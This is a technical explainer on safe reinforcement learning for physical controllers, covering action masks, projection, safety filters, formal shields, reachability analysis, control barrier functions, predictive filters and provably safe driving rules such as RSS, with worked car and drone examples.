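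On the walking robot, training took about 1.6 times as long as plain PPO with the generator mask, 2.7 times with the ray mask and 2.5 times with replacement. Stolz and colleagues left out the distributional mask because it took about 170 times as long. All three masks also need the allowed set at every step, and they acknowledge that computing a tight set can take longer than training for more steps. They consider the extra time acceptable when the set comes with a safety guarantee.

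The need for convexity is also a limit. A car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right has two separate sets of allowed steering angles, and the angles between them steer it into the obstacle. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) first train a network to produce every feasible action equally often, including actions from separate sets, using a model that checks whether an action is feasible. A second network then learns which of these actions to use for the task. The first network can make mistakes, and Theile and colleagues present the method as a way to learn faster, not as a safety guarantee.

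### What replacement and projection do to the choice

Replacement and projection change the action after the learner has proposed it and leave the learner's own distribution unchanged, so the actions the system carries out can follow quite a different distribution. In the state where the car is 46 metres from the obstacle, the controller proposes a forbidden action with probability 0.7, and each method moves that probability to other actions.

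| Method | Full braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Replacement with a random allowed action | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Replacement with full braking as the fallback | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Projection to the nearest allowed action | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Random replacement makes the car try the allowed actions more equally, which helps exploration but makes it harder to use what the controller has already learned. Projection replaces both coasting and accelerating with gentle braking, the nearest allowed action.

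In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues saw that projection tends to put the system at the edge of what is allowed, which leaves less choice at the next step. In the car example, after half a second of gentle braking the car drives at 18.75 m/s with 36.3 metres left, and only full braking is allowed. After half a second of full braking it drives at 17.5 m/s with 36.6 metres left, and both full and gentle braking are still allowed.

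### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the controller proposes to coast, the filter makes the car brake gently instead, and the reward is 1. The training algorithm needs a record of which action earned that reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to keep it:

- Credit the proposed action, so the record shows that coasting earned 1.
- Credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty because the filter had to step in.
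- Credit the action carried out, so the record shows that gentle braking earned 1.
- Store two records, one for the proposed action with the penalty and one for the action carried out.

The third record is accurate, but it does not suit every algorithm. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and here the policy's action was to coast. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that came from another source, so it can store either action and treat the filter as an expert to learn from. A mask on a list of actions removes the need to choose, because the proposed action is always the one carried out.

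In the first benchmark to compare action masking, replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum and to hold a two-dimensional drone steady. They used five algorithms, with ten random seeds for each. No run using any of the three methods had a safety violation, while the unrestricted controllers still had some after training converged.

The differences were clearer on the drone, where random replacement earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection. Both replacement and projection worked best with the penalty, which also made the restricted controllers do better than the average unrestricted one. Training the policy on the action carried out helped projection but hurt replacement, most visibly with PPO. This is probably because replacement changes the action more, so the policy is often trained on an action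 it would hardly ever have chosen.

Later results do not support this ranking well. The benchmark used the box method for masking, which had mixed results on the drone. Using the more flexible masks from 2024, Stolz and colleagues found that masking performed about as well as replacement on both drones and much better on the other two tasks. The finding that a penalty helps has more support, partly because later work explains why.

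### Projection in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines why projection makes learning difficult. At a gap of 46 metres, the car must brake at about 2 m/s² or more. If the learner proposes holding speed or accelerating, projection replaces either proposal with braking at 2 m/s². Both proposals then lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot tell that accelerating was further from safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

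The projection's effect on the learner depends on where the engineer puts it. If it is treated as part of the environment, the controller can output any action, and its critic, a second network that estimates the value of actions, learns from the results. Outside the allowed set, the true value doesn't change along the direction of the projection. A perfect critic would therefore have no slope in that direction, and the controller would get no signal to move back towards the allowed set.

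The other option is to build the projection into the policy as a final layer and calculate the gradient through it. The critic then evaluates only safe actions, so its estimates are not flat. But moving a forbidden proposal slightly, straight towards or away from the allowed set, does not change the projected action, so that part of the gradient is always exactly zero. With the projection in the environment, the signal disappears completely only if the critic is perfect, and a real critic's errors may leave enough slope to learn from.

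Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same for both designs. They also proved that the two designs produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a distribution and estimate only the value of states.

With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives a single action for each state, the designs did differ. Markgraf and colleagues trained it on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, flying a drone, navigating, and heating a building. Projection in the environment did clearly better than projection in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were close. Several runs with projection in the policy never converged.

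A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the projected action restores the missing signal. If the penalty is the square of the distance, it is 2² = 4 for holding speed and 4² = 16 for accelerating at 2 m/s², so reducing it moves the controller towards braking. For projection in the policy, Markgraf and colleagues either trained an extra critic to predict future penalties or added the penalty directly to the training objective. With the better of these two remedies, projection in the policy matched or beat projection in the environment on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

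The penalty also has a drawback, because it changes what the controller optimises. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so a controller that keeps away from the edge to avoid penalties gives up some reward. Every remedy slightly lowered A2C's results on this task. On the pendulum, with projection in the environment, too large a penalty made the results much worse.

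### Does a filter lower the final reward?

The difficulties so far concern learning, and more training might overcome them. Oh and colleagues proved that a filter does not lower the best reward a controller can eventually reach, provided the filter is permissive enough.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes only the actions that could take the system out of the recoverable set. Every training episode must start inside this set. The dynamics, reward and filter must not change over time, and the reward must be bounded.

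A state has the same optimal value whether the controller may propose any action and a perfect filter corrects it, or there is no filter and the controller may choose only safe actions. The optimal value is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows that any available choice can give. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The highest sum is therefore taken over the same actions in both problems.

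The two problems therefore have the same equation for the optimal value. Because the discount factor is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are equal. A controller within a small amount ε of the optimum with the filter is also within ε of the best controller that uses only safe actions. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter, if its other conditions still hold, such as trying enough different actions.

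The theorem's baseline is the best *safe* policy. In the earlier example of two routes to a goal, a perfect filter forces the safe detour, which is worth about 0.01 less than the risky short route. According to the theorem, that loss comes from the safety requirement, and the filter adds nothing to it.

Hand-written rules are rarely this permissive. The rule that makes a car brake within 105 metres of an obstacle at any speed forbids many safe actions, and if the best safe policy needs one of them, training cannot recover the loss. The theorem also describes a limit, without estimating how long training takes. Markgraf and colleagues note that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, so equal optimal values offer only limited practical guidance. A penalty can therefore help in experiments even though, in theory, the controller does not need to know about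 the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task the robot drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They compared two filters with two unfiltered methods over five random seeds. The unfiltered methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy algorithm, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization, which limits expected violations.

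The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the robot could still come to a stop. It had no violations in either task. The second used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method. Final returns with both filters were at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. The first filter also made learning much faster in the circle task, probably because a robot rewarded for speed near a wall otherwise spends much of its training crashing into it. It helped less in the goal task, where the direct path was often clear.

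The comparison of learning speed leaves out the work of building the filters. Oh and colleagues compared the methods over 100,000 training steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second, but training the fallback policy took 2 million. An engineer can reuse a filter for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, which spreads that work over several tasks. The theorem assumes a fixed filter, so it does not cover methods that keep improving the filter during training. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains the filter alongside the controller. Like Oh and colleagues, it puts no safety term in the controller's reward.

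### What happens when the filter is removed

Critics of masks and filters object that a controller trained behind one never learns to be safe, and the updates above support this. When a mask forbids both coasting and accelerating, their logits do not change, so the controller gets no information that they are dangerous. With projection and no penalty, a dangerous proposal receives the same reward as the safe action that replaces it. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not refute the objection, because it applies only to the controller and its filter together.

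*Safety Filtering While Training* acknowledges that a controller may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it, but describes this as no problem as long as the filter stays in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats the dependence as useful. It uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the controller is corrected during training and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

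Good evidence supports training with the filter if it is going to stay. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared controllers trained behind a shield with controllers given the same shield only after training, using five simulated systems that included an oil pump and a voltage converter. In the cruise-control task, where a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, the controller trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912. The one given the shield afterwards had an average cost of 11,371, because it had learned a strategy that the shield kept interrupting. Choosing the lowest-cost action when several safe replacements were available reduced the second figure by only 5.3 percent.

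A few experiments have removed the restriction after training, with very different results. Huang and Ontañón did so in their strategy game, and report in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the agent still behaved usefully. This is weak evidence about safety, because an invalid action in a game, such as walking into a wall, typically just wastes a move. An agent can waste some moves and still play well, but a car can't make up for a collision in the same way.

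*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) measured how often three simulated agents collided while trying to reach their goals among four obstacles, seeing only their surroundings. When the filter was removed, controllers trained with SAC collided in 98.3 percent of episodes, while those trained with IQL, which favours actions found in the recorded data, collided in 8 percent. With 16 agents, which neither had trained for, both collided in every episode. The paper attributes SAC's high collision rate to action aliasing. It attributes the collisions with 16 agents to training data that contained no crowded near-collisions, because the filter had prevented them.

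The large gap between the two algorithms shows that a filter does not always leave a controller so dependent on it. A controller that copies the corrected actions learns to avoid some of what the filter would correct, but one that searches freely for the highest estimated value can settle on proposals that were harmless only because the filter changed them.

Engineers can also teach the restriction to the controller. Zabounidis and colleagues added a second training goal, predicting which actions were valid. In three game environments this gave better results than masking alone, and the controller could then run without the mask. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* trained the controller to imitate a reference controller whose actions the filter had corrected. No version trained this way collided in its training setting, even with the filter removed.

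With 16 agents, the imitating controllers still collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes. Giving more weight to reward and less to imitation raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 percent, but also caused more collisions in the crowd. A controller trained to imitate its filter can be much safer than one that was not, but the proof covers only the filter, not the network that imitates it.

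## How is a formal shield computed?

To compute a formal shield, engineers write down how the system can move and what must never happen. An algorithm then works out which actions could lead to such an event, whereas engineers who write a mask by hand decide for themselves which actions to forbid in which states. If the system has finitely many states, the algorithm solves a game between the controller and its surroundings. Speeds and distances can take infinitely many values, so control engineers have developed other methods for them, such as reachability analysis, control barrier functions and predictive safety filters.

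### The model and the specification

The model lists the possible outcomes of each action in each state. It can be much simpler than the simulator used to train the controller, because it needs only the features that affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests leaving out the air temperature and the destination. The model must include every outcome that occurs in reality, though it may also include some that never do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. If the real system produces an outcome that the model omits, the proof no longer applies.

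Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues specify their hot-water tank like this, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then":

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

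The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for two more seconds, three in all.

Software translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that follows the system step by step and enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule. For the valve rule, the automaton's states have to record the valve's position and how long it has been there. The software then pairs the automaton's states with the model's. For the tank, this gives a game with 602 states, in which meeting the whole specification means never entering the error state.

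This works for any requirement whose violation shows up after finitely many steps, such as "reach the target within 30 minutes". "Reach the target eventually" is not such a requirement, because a drone that has not arrived yet might still do so. A shield can at least keep the drone out of states from which it could no longer arrive, such as having too little battery left.

### A game solved by hand

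The drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* flies over a grid of cells, with columns numbered from west to east and rows lettered from south to north. In the part of the grid used here, it can fly north or east, but a southwest wind may push it northeast instead. From cell 4A, for example, flying north leads to 4B or 5B, and flying east leads to 5A or 5B. Suppose a building fills cells 5A to 5D.

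To get a guarantee that holds in any wind, the algorithm ignores probabilities and treats the wind as an opponent. The drone picks a direction, and the wind then picks the worse of the two outcomes. The algorithm marks the building's cells as unsafe and works backwards from them:

1. In 4A, 4B and 4C, either direction can end in the building, so the algorithm marks these cells as dangerous. It does not mark 4D, because flying north from there leads to 4E or 5E, which are both clear of the building.
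2. In 3A and 3B, either direction can end in one of the cells marked in round 1, so the algorithm marks these two as well. From 3C, the drone can still fly north to 3D or 4D.
3. In 2A, flying north can end in 3B, and so can flying east. The algorithm marks 2A.
4. In 1A, flying north leads to 1B or 2B, and neither has a mark. No other cell qualifies, so the algorithm stops.

The allowed actions follow from the marks. An action is allowed if none of its outcomes has a mark.

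| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| C | north, east | north, east | north | dangerous (round 1) | building |
| B | north, east | north | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) | building |
| A | north | dangerous (round 3) | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) | building |

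In general, let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each round computes

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : every action in s has a possible outcome in Dₖ}

until Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ. This must happen eventually, because there are finitely many states and the algorithm never removes a mark. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

Every unmarked state has an action whose outcomes are all unmarked, so the mask meets the conditions of the earlier induction proof if the system starts in an unmarked state. From a marked state, the wind can cause a collision whatever the drone does, so no correct mask could let the drone enter one. The unmarked states are therefore exactly the recoverable set (the "winning region" in game theory), and the shield is as permissive as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both properties for their shields.

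The engineer in this example only had to specify that the drone must never be in cells 5A to 5D. A cautious engineer writing a mask by hand might have forbidden every move that could end next to the building. That mask would let the drone fly from 2A to 3A, where it would forbid every move because each one could end next to the building. The correct boundary runs diagonally and begins three columns away from the building. An engineer could work it out by hand, but would have to do so again for a taller building or a different wind. With a formal shield, the engineer changes the model and reruns the algorithm.

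The same steps produce the tank's limit of 93 litres. The algorithm marks 98 litres as dangerous if the valve must stay open for one more second, then 96 litres if it must stay open for two. It therefore rules out opening the valve at 94 litres.

### Experiments with an adversarial model

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested such a shield on a simulated drone that had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. In the model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee held however that drone flew. The learner received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The shield acted as a mask on PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm described earlier.

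On average over five runs, the learner without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded learner. The shielded learner never collided and reached that reward much faster. The absence of collisions mainly confirms that the software worked, since the simulation followed the model. The faster learning is more informative. The shield handled the difficult part of the task, avoiding the other drone, so the learner only had to find an efficient route.

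Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in which the learner had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded learner soon managed this, but the unshielded one never found an effective way to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

Assuming the worst can also reduce reward. In a second drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with random wind, a shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way around the buildings, and that drone earned less reward than drones whose shields accepted a small risk.

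### Reachability analysis

A car's speed and distance have no finite list of values to mark. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis replaces the marks with a number for each state, which measures how close the system will come to harm if it does its best to avoid it. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign for states that are already unsafe. The value of a state is

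V(x) = the highest value, over all control sequences, of the lowest l along the path from x.

The recoverable set consists of all states in which V(x) is at least 0.

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, l is the gap g. The best control is full braking, which takes v²/(2b) metres to stop the car, so V = g − v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², V is 6 metres when the gap is 46 metres and −10 metres when the gap is 30 metres.

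Most systems have no such simple formula, and software has to solve an equation for V. If f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under control u, and ∇V is the gradient of V, then the equation for an unlimited time horizon is

min{ max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u), l(x) − V(x) } = 0.

∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. The equation means that V never exceeds the present distance and that some control can always keep V from falling. Where V is below the present distance, no control can raise it, and the best one keeps it constant. The car's formula satisfies this condition. With acceleration u, V changes at the rate −v − (v/b)u, which is 0 under full braking (u = −b) and −20 m/s when the car coasts at 20 m/s. The fallback controller applies the control that maximises the rate of change of V.

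The solver starts with V = l, which is correct for a horizon of zero, and lengthens the horizon step by step until V stops changing. This corresponds to marking cells in rounds. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this method for systems with few state variables and known equations, because it comes closest to the full recoverable set.

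A filter based on V can let the learned controller act until V approaches 0, then switch to the fallback. This blocks few actions, but Wang and colleagues warn that the commands can flip back and forth if the learned controller keeps driving the system toward the boundary.

The main limit is the number of state variables, since standard solvers store V on a grid. With 100 points for each variable, a system with three variables needs a million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at about five or six variables and notes that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Engineers therefore usually compute V in advance, although *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor in real time.

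Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But an approximation can be wrong near the boundary, so the proof for the exact V does not apply to it.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function also gives each state a number, h(x), which is at least 0 in a chosen safe set. This set can be smaller than the recoverable set, so the engineer does not have to solve the reachability equation. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The controller may use only those controls u that satisfy

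∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = κh for a positive constant κ. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave.

At each step, the filter looks for the control closest to the proposed one, u_p:

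minimise |u − u_p|² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

If the control enters the equations of motion linearly, as an engine's force does, action projection is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve small quadratic programs quickly enough for a control loop.

The value function V = g − v²/(2b) can serve as h for the car. The condition then becomes u ≤ κbh/v − b. At 20 m/s it gives these limits:

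| Gap | h | Highest allowed acceleration, κ = 1 per second | Highest allowed acceleration, κ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 46 m | 6 m | −3.5 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

If the learned controller chooses to coast at 50 metres, the filter with κ = 1 makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s², while the filter with κ = 2 does not intervene yet. Both make it brake fully at 40 metres. A lower κ therefore corrects earlier and more gently, but blocks more safe actions. The guarantee assumes that the filter updates continuously, so software that updates at intervals needs a discrete-time version of the condition or a safety margin.

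Finding a valid h is the hard part. Suppose the engineer assumes the brakes can manage 8 m/s² and uses h = g − v²/16. At the edge of this set, the filter requires braking at 8 m/s², which the real brakes cannot deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive tests that show in advance where safety and actuator limits conflict, but only for systems with linear equations.

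Using the gap itself as h fails for a different reason. The gap shrinks at the rate v whatever the accelerator and brakes do at that moment, so the condition does not contain the control. One solution is a high-order control barrier function, which applies the condition repeatedly, to the gap's rate of change as well as to the gap.

Wang and colleagues note that for some systems with a special structure, engineers can write down a valid h with almost no computation, although limits on the controls make this harder. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, turn a known convex control invariant set directly into a barrier function. The set must be computed first, but standard methods can do this for many industrial systems with limits on states and controls. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via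 Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that barrier functions are more short-sighted than reachability analysis, which accounts for the future path from the start.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids much of the advance computation by planning at every step. It searches for a sequence of N controls that

minimises |u₀ − u_p|² subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), no unsafe xₖ, and x_N in a terminal set.

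Here f gives the next state instead of a rate of change, and the terminal set is a small control invariant set that the engineer already knows. The system applies only u₀ and plans again at the next step. If no plan exists, it uses the last valid one.

For the car, the terminal set can contain all states in which the car is stopped in front of the obstacle. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s and updates its control every half-second. Full braking lowers its speed by 2.5 m/s per step, so the car needs eight steps to stop. With a horizon of N = 8 steps, the filter would make the car brake even with a kilometre of clear road ahead, because coasting for one step leaves only seven steps for braking. With N = 9, the car may coast for one step if there is enough room. A short horizon therefore keeps the car safe but makes the filter less permissive, while a longer one takes more computing time.

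The computing time also depends on the equations. With linear equations and convex constraints, the filter solves a quadratic program. With nonlinear equations, the problem is usually nonconvex, and a solver may fail to find a plan in time even if one exists. In that case, following the last valid plan keeps the system safe as long as the model is accurate.

The real system will drift from the plan if the model has errors. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) surrounds the planned path with a tube that widens over time and contains the real path with a chosen probability. The filter then plans with tighter limits so that the whole tube stays clear of unsafe states. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the model can still leave the filter without a valid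 plan. They added a second planning problem that always has a solution because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. They proved that it steers the system back towards states from which the original filter works.

### Shields from a partitioned state space

Brorholt and colleagues divide the continuous state space into a grid of cells and solve the same game as for the drone. Cell B counts as a possible successor of cell A if the system can move from at least one point in A into B within one control period. A cell is unsafe if any point in it is unsafe. They prove that a shield that is safe for the cells is also safe for the continuous system.

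The cells make the shield more cautious. For the car, a cell might cover gaps from 40 to 50 metres and speeds from 20 to 25 m/s. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 49 metres can stop in time, but one at 25 m/s with a gap of 40 metres cannot, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as dangerous. Cells that lead to it can then count as dangerous too, and so on back until even the starting state is considered unsafe. Smaller cells reduce the problem but make the computation take longer.

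Brorholt and colleagues measured how much computation this takes for a simulated ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Every tenth of a second, the player chooses whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. The state has two variables, height and velocity, but the fine grid had 3.6 million cells. Finding the possible successors took 41 hours with a reachability tool, which may include too many successors but never misses one. The resulting shield is safe by construction. With larger cells, the tool could not prove that any safe strategy existed.

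Simulating the ball from 16 starting points in each cell took only 19 minutes, and the resulting shield had no failures in a million test episodes with a player that acted at random. However, sampling can miss a cell that the ball could reach next, so this faster method lacks the guarantee that distinguishes a formal shield from one that has only passed many tests. With larger cells and only four points in each, the tests did find an unsafe run.

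Choosing better coordinates can reduce the number of cells. The boundary of the car's recoverable set curves across a grid of gap and speed, so large cells fit it badly. If the engineer replaces the gap with g − v²/(2b), the boundary becomes a straight line that can follow the cell edges. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) used transformations in three case studies and outperformed the standard method by several orders of magnitude. Finding a suitable transformation required knowledge of the system in two of the studies. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates the computation and lets the user choose a different cell size for each variable.

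### How large a system can be

The backward search is fast for a given game, but the game grows exponentially with the number of variables. One drone on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 possible positions, two drones have 10,000 joint positions, and five have 10 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit can only handle small state spaces because it stores every state individually. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent groups of states with formulas.

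Leaving out detail can shrink a large problem. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a controller to drive a simulated car around a block. The controller received the car's exact position and heading, but the shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the shielded car never crashed. The problem can also be divided. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel.

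Online shielding saves work by analysing only the states the system may soon reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested it on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and chooses a direction only at crossings. While the learner's snake is in a corridor, the software calculates the risk of each choice at the next crossing, for every position the other snake could have reached by then.

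The online method took less than a second to look 17 steps ahead in all 200 measured computations. An earlier shield for a similar game on a map of comparable size took about six hours to compute, even though it looked only 10 steps ahead, because it covered every state in advance. The games and computers were different, and the online method has to repeat its calculation at every crossing, but the gap is large enough to show the method's advantage.

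The computing time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and at nearly 30 steps it averaged more than 10 seconds. A calculation also has no maximum duration, so the system needs a safe fallback if the answer is late. A robot in a factory corridor can stop and wait, but a car at 20 m/s keeps moving during the delay. The limited horizon is also a weakness, because an action can look safe for 17 steps and still lead to a state where harm is unavoidable.

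## Can a hand-written rule set be proved correct?

Engineers can prove a hand-written rule set correct if they also write a model of the system it restricts. The proof gives the same guarantee as a formal shield because the same induction applies to both.

Written rules also have practical advantages. The shield for the bouncing ball needed a grid of 3.6 million cells. The stopping-distance rule for a car is one line of arithmetic that holds for any speed, gap or braking rate, and a controller can evaluate it almost instantly. Readers can see which braking rate the formula assumes, and investigators can ask which assumption was wrong after an accident.

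A formal shield also depends on a specification that people write. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that even "never collide" needs careful wording. If the definition is loose, the software may be able to verify only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at a junction.

### A proved rule for cruise control

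In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) proved that a rule for following another car is correct and used the rule as an action mask. They wrote the rule and the physics as one small program in differential dynamic logic, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ is true in every state the program α can reach. In their program, the controller repeatedly picks an acceleration, and the gap and relative speed then change according to the laws of motion for up to T seconds.

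Let g be the gap and v the speed at which the follower is closing in. Braking lowers v at the rate b, and accelerating raises it at the rate a. The follower has three options:

- It may always brake.
- It may accelerate if g ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).
- It may keep its relative speed constant if that speed is zero.

The condition for accelerating is the formula from the stopping-distance example, with closing speed in place of speed. The proof relies on the inequality g ≥ v²/(2b), which is true at the start and stays true under every allowed action. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, which covers all positive values of a, b and T.

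A safety proof does not show that a rule set is permissive, and the last option is stricter than it needs to be. When a car is slowly closing on a leader a kilometre ahead, the rules let it accelerate or brake but not hold its speed, even though holding its speed is safer than accelerating.

The ModelPlex algorithm derives two runtime checks from the proved program. The controller monitor tests whether the program allows a proposed action, and serves as the mask. After an action, the model monitor tests whether the equations could have produced the observed change in state from that action. Fulton and Platzer proved that if the real system always matches the model, every state the learner visits is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

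The real system can fail to match the model. The model assumes that the follower's choice alone sets the relative acceleration, so it doesn't cover a leader that suddenly brakes. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the software lifts the mask and lets the learner choose any action, on the reasoning that rules derived from a wrong model may forbid the action that would help. This choice is debatable because a fallback controller could take over instead, though no proof would cover it in that situation either.

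Fulton and Platzer tested the method with Q-learning in a simple simulation, running each trained controller from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the masked controller never crashed, but it followed the leader steadily from only 473 states. From the other 12,375, it fell so far behind that it lost the leader. The unmasked controller crashed from 10,492 states and followed steadily from 72. The results agree with the theorem, but neither controller had learned to follow well.

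In another test, the simulator had a 5 percent chance of moving the cars 2 units closer together, which the model did not allow for. The masked controllers then crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, depending on how long they had trained. A model monitor can detect such a jump only after it has happened. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes. At the highest level of disturbance, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

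Later work has extended the method. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) changes the model, the control software and the proof together, so that a corrected model still has a valid proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies the same logic to neural networks. Model size still limits the method. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that such proofs have mostly dealt with models with few variables, such as the positions and velocities of two cars.

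### A minimum distance behind a braking car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that does allow for a leader that brakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They began with five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
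3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

They then turned these rules into mathematics. For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_accel throughout the response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start.

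Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres to stop, the same as in the earlier table for a car that accelerates towards a stationary obstacle. The front car needs 400/16 = 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 29.35 metres.

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then make the "proper response". It may accelerate at up to a_accel during the response time, but after that it must brake at b_min or more until the situation is no longer dangerous or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again while the situation is dangerous.

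The proof proceeds by induction from one safe moment to the next. If the situation never becomes dangerous, no collision can happen, because the gap would have to fall below d first. If it does become dangerous, the gap at that moment is just large enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car stops. If the car stops, the next safe moment is when it starts again. In either case, the argument repeats from the next safe moment.

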